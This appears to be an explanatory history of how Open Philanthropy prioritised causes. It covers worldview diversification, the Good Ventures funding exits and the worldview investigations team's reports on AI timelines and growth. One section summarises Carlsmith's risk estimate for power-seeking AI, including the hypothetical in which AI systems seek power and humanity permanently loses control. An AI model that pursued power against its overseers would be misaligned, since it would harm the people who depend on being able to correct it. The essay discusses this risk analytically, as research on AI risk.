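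The framework and the thinking behind it did affect grants. Karnofsky and Berger, in *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022*, wrote that the funder had moved towards a more unified way of measuring return on investment, which let it compare causes more explicitly. They gave this as one reason for rethinking the four US policy causes it had chosen in 2014 and 2015:

- **Criminal justice reform** became an independent organisation, Just Impact, with $50 million in seed funding.
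- **Macroeconomic policy** grants in the US came to an end, after the economy recovered quickly from the most recent recession.
- **Immigration policy** received only occasional grants, because the staff had never had a clear theory of how to win political support for much larger flows of people.
- **Land use reform** looked better than before. A review of past grants put the returns well above the threshold, and the staff considered expanding the work.

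Each cause also had reasons of its own, so the framework doesn't fully explain the funding decisions. The 2019 finding had no quick effect on criminal justice, where the programme's annual budget stayed about level from 2017 until the spin-out in 2021. (Its published grants jump in 2019 because several covered more than one year.) Support for GiveWell's recommendations did rise, from $100 million in 2020 to $300 million in 2021, which is consistent with the funder having found those charities hard to beat.

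*Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* (Oehlsen 2024), published in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, describes how the funder chooses focus areas by their expected net benefits. Emily Oehlsen ran the funder's global health and well-being (GHW) work, but her paper does not cover the farm animal grants in the same portfolio. The funder later published its staff's guide to rough calculations, *How Open Phil uses back-of-the-envelope calculations for GHW*.

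### Worldview diversification

Muehlhauser had asked for a more systematic way to divide money between worldviews, and the funder attempted one in its January 2018 update. Karnofsky identified three worldviews. In the long-termist one, a grant's value depends on how it affects the long-run future of civilisation. In the other two, it depends on benefits over a shorter period, counting only humans in one and animals as well in the other. Open Philanthropy would split its capital into "buckets" and use separate standards to decide how to spend each one.

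The size of a bucket would depend on how plausible the staff found the worldview, how much would be at stake if it were true, what bargains the worldviews might strike if they were separate people, and practical considerations. For example, long-termists and near-termists could agree to give the long-termists extra money if the risk of civilisation collapsing within a century turns out to be above some level, and the near-termists extra if it is below another. Both might accept this before knowing the risk, because money would then go where it was most useful.

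Karnofsky expected to recommend at least half of all capital for long-termist work and around 10% for "straightforward charity", which meant GiveWell's recommendations for the time being. He also expected to set aside at least $50 million a year each for policy and scientific research. He left open how much funding for farm animal welfare would grow. He did not calculate the 10% figure, but he thought less than 1% would clearly be too little and more than 50% too much.

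The funder used the scheme to set a budget almost immediately. It divided the 10% into two halves, one to spend at a steady rate each year and the other to spend whenever GiveWell thought it would do the most good. After some smoothing and rounding, this produced a 2017 budget of $75 million for GiveWell's top charities, up from $50 million the year before. Open Philanthropy's *2018 Allocation to GiveWell Top Charities* (2018) applied the same method and arrived at $64 million.

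Critics had long objected that a funder that wants to do the most good shouldn't spread its money this widely. By the funder's own rough estimates, $29 could avert one year of imprisonment through one criminal justice project, or about 1,100 to 7,250 years of cage confinement through campaigns for hens (38 to 250 years per dollar). The criminal justice project is better only if a year of one person's freedom is worth more than sparing hens all those years in cages. Doubt about whether hens matter doesn't justify spreading the money, because someone who thinks they might matter should probably give them nearly everything, and someone who is sure they don't should give them nothing.

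Karnofsky's main reply was that this reasoning is circular. Many people favour conventional giving because they distrust explicit estimates of things like moral weight, and using another explicit estimate to settle that doubt assumes it has already been answered. He added that a funder with all its money in animal causes would have less influence on other philanthropists, and that if all the money went to long-termist causes, nobody could observe most of the results.

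He also argued from the example of an unusually good opportunity to help people. Suppose each dollar spent on campaigns for hens does the equivalent of five years of good for a human, and GiveWell's charities do one year's worth for $500. Then someone finds a neglected treatment that would improve two million human years for $1 million, or two per dollar. That is 1,000 times better than GiveWell's charities, but less than half as good as the hen campaigns. Karnofsky thought there was a strong intuitive case for funding the treatment anyway.

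These replies give reasons to fund more than one worldview but do little to justify any particular share. Karnofsky called an equal split "a blunt and unprincipled approach to uncertainty". His additions made it less blunt, but the staff would still have to choose their own weight for each worldview, and the funders behind Good Ventures would make the final decision.

By 2021 the division had become part of how the organisation was run, with Karnofsky overseeing a longtermism portfolio and Berger overseeing one for global health and well-being. Open Philanthropy's later overview of its approach keeps the basic policy of 2016 and the argument from diminishing returns, but doesn't include a formula for the shares.

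### Uncertainty and coordination with other donors

On the remaining two groups, the funder changed its practice more than it answered the questions directly. In March 2017 Muehlhauser said that the funder planned to write more about decisions under uncertainty, and he repeated the hope in his study of consciousness that June. The most substantial treatment is in the January 2018 update, which keeps the hardest cases in separate buckets. If nobody can say how to weigh a speculative probability against a solid one, each bucket can use its own method. That lets a funder act, but it doesn't provide the single set of principles that Muehlhauser asked for. Karnofsky still listed the literature on uncertainty between moral views as something to investigate over the following year.

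He did draw on academic work, citing a 2017 paper by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and Toby Ord for the claim that long-termism has the most at stake, and William MacAskill's 2014 thesis for the problem of choosing units. The funder also supported the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research centre that worked on such questions.

The funder also studied how accurate long-range forecasts tend to be and scored its own predictions about grants. That work helps with questions that eventually get an answer, such as whether a campaign will succeed, but it can't help much with whether a trout is conscious. Muehlhauser suggested that people could bet even on that question by letting a poll of leading scientists 40 years from now decide it. At odds of 100 to 1, he would have bet that they would judge at least one species of fish to be conscious.

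On donor coordination, the 2018 scheme changed how the funder set its largest recurring gift. Under splitting, the gift had depended on the size of the charities' funding gap. The $75 million for 2017 was instead a share of the funder's own capital, and Open Philanthropy quoted GiveWell's explanation that the sum did not depend on the size of the gaps or on what others would give. Small donors therefore had less reason to worry that their gifts merely saved Good Ventures money, although their gifts could still affect which charities received the $75 million.

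That rule doesn't answer Muehlhauser's question about a single organisation whose donors might wait or rush to give because the funder matches them. Karnofsky did suggest a way to account for other donors when sizing the buckets. If two worldviews seemed equally appealing but 99% of the world's philanthropy already followed one, the funder might reasonably give more to the other.

### What Good Ventures would not fund

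In 2024, Good Ventures announced that it would leave a handful of "sub-causes" that made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. By default, it would also not enter new causes in the near term. It said that it had expanded too quickly, that each new field took up its leaders' time and energy, and that it wanted to concentrate on work those leaders felt more "bought in" to. It also said that the decision was its own, not that of Open Philanthropy's staff, and that it was very likely leaving significant opportunities to do good.

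The announcement did not name the sub-causes. People who worked in the affected fields listed wild animal welfare, the welfare of invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, and work on digital minds, meaning AI systems that might have experiences. Open Philanthropy confirmed that its staff had wanted to explore whether digital minds could be moral patients and that Good Ventures did not plan to fund this. Some organisations close to the rationality community also lost access to the money, including the one that runs LessWrong.

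Moskovitz discussed his reasons in public at some length. He generally thought the work was valuable in expectation, but every field he funded took attention, energy and political influence as well as money, and he felt responsible for what grantees did. He was willing to accept those demands where he had conviction, which he lacked on insect welfare, for example. He thought he could be persuaded to fund insects ahead of chickens, cows or pigs, but a long time thinking about it had not persuaded him.

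Invertebrates and AI systems are also at the bottom of Muehlhauser's table. He gave crabs a 20% chance of having a kind of consciousness he would care about, and thought that even if crabs and insects were conscious, they might have several orders of magnitude less moral weight than most mammals. A funder that only maximised expected value could still have supported work to help them, because there are so many. His research had helped extend the grants from hens to fish, but whether they were extended further depended on what two donors were willing to back.

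Good Ventures later reversed part of the decision. On 1 October 2025 Open Philanthropy reported that Good Ventures was open to supporting work on digital minds and the moral patienthood of AI. It would also consider, case by case, a wider range of grants in right-of-centre AI policy and in a few smaller areas, such as research on the long-term future. The update did not mention wild animals or invertebrates.

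## The worldview investigations and their link to the post

About two years after Muehlhauser's post, Open Philanthropy set up a team to examine the beliefs behind its giving. The team worked mostly on AI, which the post had barely mentioned.

### A team for debatable beliefs

In *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*, Karnofsky announced a new function "tentatively called 'worldview investigations'". Staff would identify debatable views that played a key role in choosing causes, examine the arguments for and against them, and publish the results for outsiders to criticise. His only example was the view that there is a nontrivial chance of transformative AI by 2036. Nick Beckstead led the work at first. Karnofsky hoped to have fairly thorough write-ups of one or two such beliefs by 2020. Until its priorities were clearer, Open Philanthropy would hold money in reserve rather than expand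 its budgets.

Joe Carlsmith joined at the beginning of 2019 and eventually led the team. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he recalled an early meeting about its purpose. The goal was for a thoughtful person who did not trust the funder's staff or advisers to be able to understand its views on AI, and then either be persuaded or explain where those views were wrong. The model was GiveWell's public write-ups on bednets. Few people would read such reports in full, but anyone could check parts of them. One summary of the hypotheses was "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad".

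The work went slowly, and Karnofsky called it "significantly more challenging than expected" in *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020*. The questions drew on several fields without matching the methods of any one of them, so an analyst had to learn several literatures while knowing they would never be truly expert in any. The team had started on a number of questions about AI risk but now narrowed its work to one: whether there was a strong case for a reasonable likelihood of transformative AI within a couple of decades. It had three late-stage drafts and had hired one new person, Tom Davidson.

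### Where "at least 10%" came from

The belief about 2036 is older than Muehlhauser's list. On 6 May 2016, in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more, though he was highly confident only that it was at least 1%. Open Philanthropy later confirmed that "by 2036" means 20 years from that forecast.

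To make the forecast easier to judge, Karnofsky gave some concrete conditions under which AI would count as transformative. One was that AI could do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, unaided and at about the cost of human workers.

Karnofsky had a survey of AI researchers in which the median year for a 10% chance of AI that could do most human jobs was 2024, and the mean was 2034. He suspected that the researchers had answered off the cuff, so he relied more on long discussions with three technical advisers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. They worked on a list of the main unsolved problems in AI. The list was not clearly long, and no problem on it clearly required decades of trial and error. Their views together pointed to a chance of 10% or more. For comparison, Karnofsky gave a chance of 5% or less that meat grown from stem cells would become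 competitive with ordinary meat in the same period.

The advisers were his close friends, and he acknowledged that they were not a representative sample. Most of the conversations were also undocumented, so he did not expect his post to convince many outsiders.

The forecast affected how highly the funder ranked AI, but not whether it would work on AI. Karnofsky wrote in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published the same year, that AI would still be important enough to be a focus area if the 20-year chance were negligible, but would not get the same priority that year.

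Muehlhauser had also briefly studied AI timelines in 2016. In the March 2017 post, he used the 10% figure only as an example of uncertainty. By the time Karnofsky wrote the review of 2019, the forecast had become the worldview investigations team's only subject.

### What the reports estimated

Carlsmith, Davidson, Ajeya Cotra and David Roodman wrote the main reports. Open Philanthropy's *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff* is a guide to most of them. The table lists the reports' results at the time of publication.

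| Report | Question | Headline result |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, brain computation (2020) | How much computing power would match a human brain? | 10¹⁵ operations a second is more likely than not enough |
| Cotra, biological anchors (2020) | When could someone afford to train transformative AI? | Even odds by about 2050 |
| Roodman, long-run growth (2020) | Where does the long history of world output point? | The model's median path reaches infinity in 2047 |
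| Davidson, semi-informative priors (2021) | How likely is human-level AI, judging by past research efforts? | About 8% by 2036 |
| Davidson, explosive growth (2021) | Could AI make economies grow far faster? | Growth ten times as fast is plausible by 2100 |
| Carlsmith, power-seeking AI (2021) | Will AI systems that seek power cause an existential catastrophe by 2070? | About 5% |

Carlsmith compared four ways of estimating the brain's computing power, including what it would take to simulate its known mechanisms and what physics allows given the energy the brain uses. Cotra used estimates of this kind to work out how much computation it might take to train a transformative system. Her comparisons included the computation a human brain performs while growing up and all the computation that evolution performed. She then projected when better algorithms, cheaper computing and larger budgets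 would make the training feasible. In 2022 she changed her median date from about 2050 to about 2040.

Davidson's report on priors deliberately leaves out how AI works. It treats each year since the field began in 1956 as an attempt that might have succeeded, and lowers the estimated chance of success after each failure. If the first-year chance was 1 in 300, then after 64 failed years the chance of success in the 16 years from 2020 to 2036 is 16 ÷ (299 + 64 + 16), or about 4%. A first-year chance of 1 in 100 gives about 9%. Davidson's central estimate of 8% also allows for the growth of research and computing, which makes a recent year count for more than an early one.

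In 2016 Karnofsky was "fairly (not highly) confident" that a maximally thorough investigation would also give 10% or more. The reports partly support this. Cotra's forecast put the chance by 2036 above 10%, while Davidson's put it at 8%, though his method ignores most of the evidence about AI itself. Karnofsky's own organisation employed both researchers, so the reports were not an independent test of his view.

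Roodman fitted a model to thousands of years of estimates of world output. Growth had tended to speed up as the economy got larger, so the fitted curve reaches infinity around 2047. Output cannot become infinite, so the result is better read as a reason to doubt that the steady growth of the last century will continue than as a forecast.

Davidson's growth report examines how AI might cause such an acceleration. A larger economy can support more people who produce ideas, and their ideas make the economy larger still. That loop weakened once countries stopped having more children as they grew richer, but AI that could replace most workers might restore it. The richest economies have grown by about 2% a year since 1900, so growth ten times as fast would be about 20% a year. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* quotes Davidson's conclusion that economics gives no good reason to dismiss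 transformative AI this century. Davidson also published reviews by economists, some of them sceptical, along with his replies.

For power-seeking AI, Carlsmith broke the catastrophe into six steps and estimated the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened:

- People can build capable, planning AI systems by 2070: 65%.
- They have strong incentives to do so: 80%.
- Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use: 40%.
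- Some systems do seek power in ways that cause great damage: 65%.
- This grows until humanity permanently loses power: 40%.
- That loss is an existential catastrophe: 95%.

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5%. The result is sensitive to the middle steps, since raising the two 40% figures to 60% would bring it to almost 12%. In 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

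In 2023, Davidson published another report on "AI fast". He asked how long it would take to go from AI that can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can automate all of them, and gave roughly even odds that it would take less than three years.

Just over half of the 20 years in the 2016 forecast had passed by December 2026. Cotra and Carlsmith both revised their estimates towards AI being nearer or more dangerous. Open Philanthropy noted in its guide that recent advances had led many experts to expect transformative AI sooner, and encouraged readers to prefer its newer work to anything from before 2023. It also wrote that it had no institutional view on AI and that its staff often disagreed.

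### Whether the reports changed grants

Karnofsky considered the investigations crucial for dividing capital between long-termist and near-termist giving, and for setting priorities within long-termist giving. In the introduction to his *Most Important Century* series, he wrote that the team's "extensive research" and discussions among effective altruists had convinced him that humanity faces huge risks and opportunities this century, and he made these his focus. He oversaw the longtermism portfolio from 2021, so a change in his views could affect a great deal of money.

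None of this connects a particular AI report to a particular grant. Carlsmith wrote of "such a direct path from research to concrete impact" but did not give an example from the team's work. The funder had also made AI a major priority in 2016, before the team existed, and in January 2018 Karnofsky already expected at least half of its capital to go to long-termist work. The reports probably strengthened and explained the funder's commitment to AI more than they created it.

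The team's work on human welfare has a clearer link to funding. After the first AI reports came out, Karnofsky wrote in *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021* that the team was also updating the value the funder placed on a DALY and studying the wider benefits of economic growth. Karnofsky and Berger listed the result, the revised framework of 2021, among the year's worldview investigations, although it was written by Berger and Peter Favaloro, who worked on near-termist causes. The framework changed the threshold for grants and dealt with a problem from the 2017 list, how to compare gains in health with gains in income.

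### Muehlhauser's advice on doing the work

Muehlhauser's *Reasoning Transparency*, published by Open Philanthropy in December 2017, advises writers on how to help readers decide how much to change their minds. He recommends opening with a summary that links to the supporting sections, indicating which considerations matter most, and stating how confident the writer is in each major claim and why. The reason can be weak as long as the writer admits it. In one example, he warned that his cost estimates came from vague memories of conversations and could be wrong by a factor of ten. His first example of stated confidence was Karnofsky's "at least 10%".

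His model was GiveWell's review of the Against Malaria Foundation, which had 125 endnotes, but he thought most analysts should not go to such lengths.

By 2022, in *Tips for conducting worldview investigations*, he was more worried that researchers would fail to finish. He advised them to address the big question directly and give a numerical answer, even though they could not fully justify it and would revise it later. He also told them to share rough drafts early and avoid "rabbit holes" that would not change the approximate answer. He thought the work suited people who could break up a vague question, learn a technical subject quickly, and choose what to study next based on what they needed to know for a decision.

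Even investigations that were finished quickly could be long. Muehlhauser counted about 1,185 pages in the series on when transformative AI might arrive. He thought single papers under 100 pages typically contributed little to strategic understanding, because they could not be thorough enough to persuade anyone or support later work. He learned more from efforts that took one to five years of full-time work. One example was Saif Khan's series on semiconductor supply chains, where he could see the overall case only around the eighth paper.

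A commenter found this odd, since research has long progressed through short papers that other people criticise and combine, and Khan's own series seemed to show that this works. The commenter thought publishing the pieces first would bring more feedback and show which ideas deserved a long report. Muehlhauser agreed that small pieces can build on one another. But in his experience this almost never succeeds when the pieces have different authors, because a single author or team carries over background knowledge that isn't written down.

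His reply is a better defense of sustained effort by one team than of long documents. Khan's papers had continuity and were published early. Muehlhauser's own list of worldview investigations includes Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, which he put at about 90 pages.

### A later list tied to decisions

In February 2022 Karnofsky published a similar list, *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century*. He explained what each answer might allow funders to do, which Muehlhauser had mostly left readers to guess. For example, he asked how hard it will be to align AI, meaning to make it pursue the goals its developers intend. Given good arguments that it will be very hard, funders could spend heavily on spreading those arguments and on getting developers to coordinate. Given good arguments that it won't be, they could help the countries and companies most likely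 to use AI wisely to move faster.

He also asked how long-termist funders should invest their money. They had tens of billions of dollars between them, so an extra percentage point of return each year for ten years could easily be worth over $1 billion. Another question was which AI alignment result would deserve a $1 billion prize.

Karnofsky also wrote for a different audience from Muehlhauser, who had addressed scholars and scientists with relevant expertise. Karnofsky thought that a talented generalist with no background in AI could become one of the 25 most broadly knowledgeable people on alignment within a year. He suggested that readers test themselves by first trying to picture a day's work on a question, then spending a day on it, and later setting aside four weeks. He estimated that fewer than 20 people at organisations worked full-time on such questions, and hoped to explore funding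 or prizes for more.

This format makes it much clearer why the answers matter, but does less to make the questions answerable. Karnofsky called most of them "vague, open-ended, and generally intimidating", and he did not say how hard alignment would have to look before funders should choose one course over the other. His list is also narrower. It is almost entirely about AI and leaves out animals and coordination between donors.

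### Whether the post seeded the investigations

The post and the team do have some connections. Muehlhauser led the 2018 recruiting drive that brought in five full-time research staff, whose major priorities were to include worldview investigations. The March post had promised his report on moral patienthood, and in the review of 2019 Karnofsky described that report as "the closest thing we have to a completed, public worldview investigation writeup". Muehlhauser later listed it as a past example of a worldview investigation.

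But he had begun the report before he published the list, so the list did not lead to it. The team's central question, when transformative AI will arrive, was not among the nineteen example questions. It goes back to Karnofsky's 2016 forecast and Muehlhauser's study from the same year. Neither Karnofsky nor Berger mentioned the post in the text of the annual reviews for 2018 to 2021. When Karnofsky announced the team, he referred readers to the January 2018 update as the last extensive public account of how the funder set priorities.

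Another difference is that Muehlhauser had asked outside researchers for help, while the team's own staff did most of its research. *Reasoning Transparency* is more likely than the list to have influenced the team, since Karnofsky wanted write-ups "with strong reasoning transparency". The list and the team most likely both grew out of the funder's older worry that its choices rested on debatable beliefs.

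Rethink Priorities also has a Worldview Investigation Team, which works on questions much closer to the 2017 list. The team produced the Moral Weight Project, studied alternatives to maximising expected value and built tools for dividing money between causes (Fischer, Clatterbuck and colleagues, 2024, *AMA*). In one tool, users apply several moral views to decide how to spend a budget. Hayley Clatterbuck found that the recommendations changed a great deal depending on whether the views were combined by a vote or each determined how a share of the money was spent. This bears directly on Muehlhauser's request for a more formal method of worldview diversification. When a reader asked how far Open Philanthropy relied on the team's advice, Bob Fischer replied that several Open Philanthropy staff had reviewed the work positively, but that he could not comment on the organisation's internal decisions.

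### How the teams ended

Open Philanthropy's own worldview investigations team wound down in the second half of 2025. Carlsmith left at the end of October to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. That same year, the funder closed a separate team that had worked on priorities within global catastrophic risks, such as those from AI and pandemics.

Neither closure seems to have been announced publicly. After the funder became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, a forum user called Ozzie wrote that he had heard the priorities team was gone and was a bit sad about it. David Bernard, who had led that team for its last year, replied with an explanation. He had joined the funder in January 2024 from Rethink Priorities' team, according to his Coefficient Giving staff page.

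Bernard wrote that the priorities team "never really achieved product-market fit". Grantmakers in each field had more expertise and better contacts than his team. A separate research team worked better in global health, where it could explore new literatures and build quantitative models. His team had ended up supporting assorted projects and trying to improve how the funder evaluated grants. Its leaders decided that this work was not on track to answer their most important questions and that its staff could do more good elsewhere.

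The worldview investigations team, by contrast, ended because its members left for other jobs. Bernard wrote that no one in leadership had decided to close it. The two closures left the catastrophic-risk side with little dedicated capacity for pure research, although Bernard thought that grantmaking there overlapped with research in practice. The leaders were considering other arrangements but had not yet chosen one.
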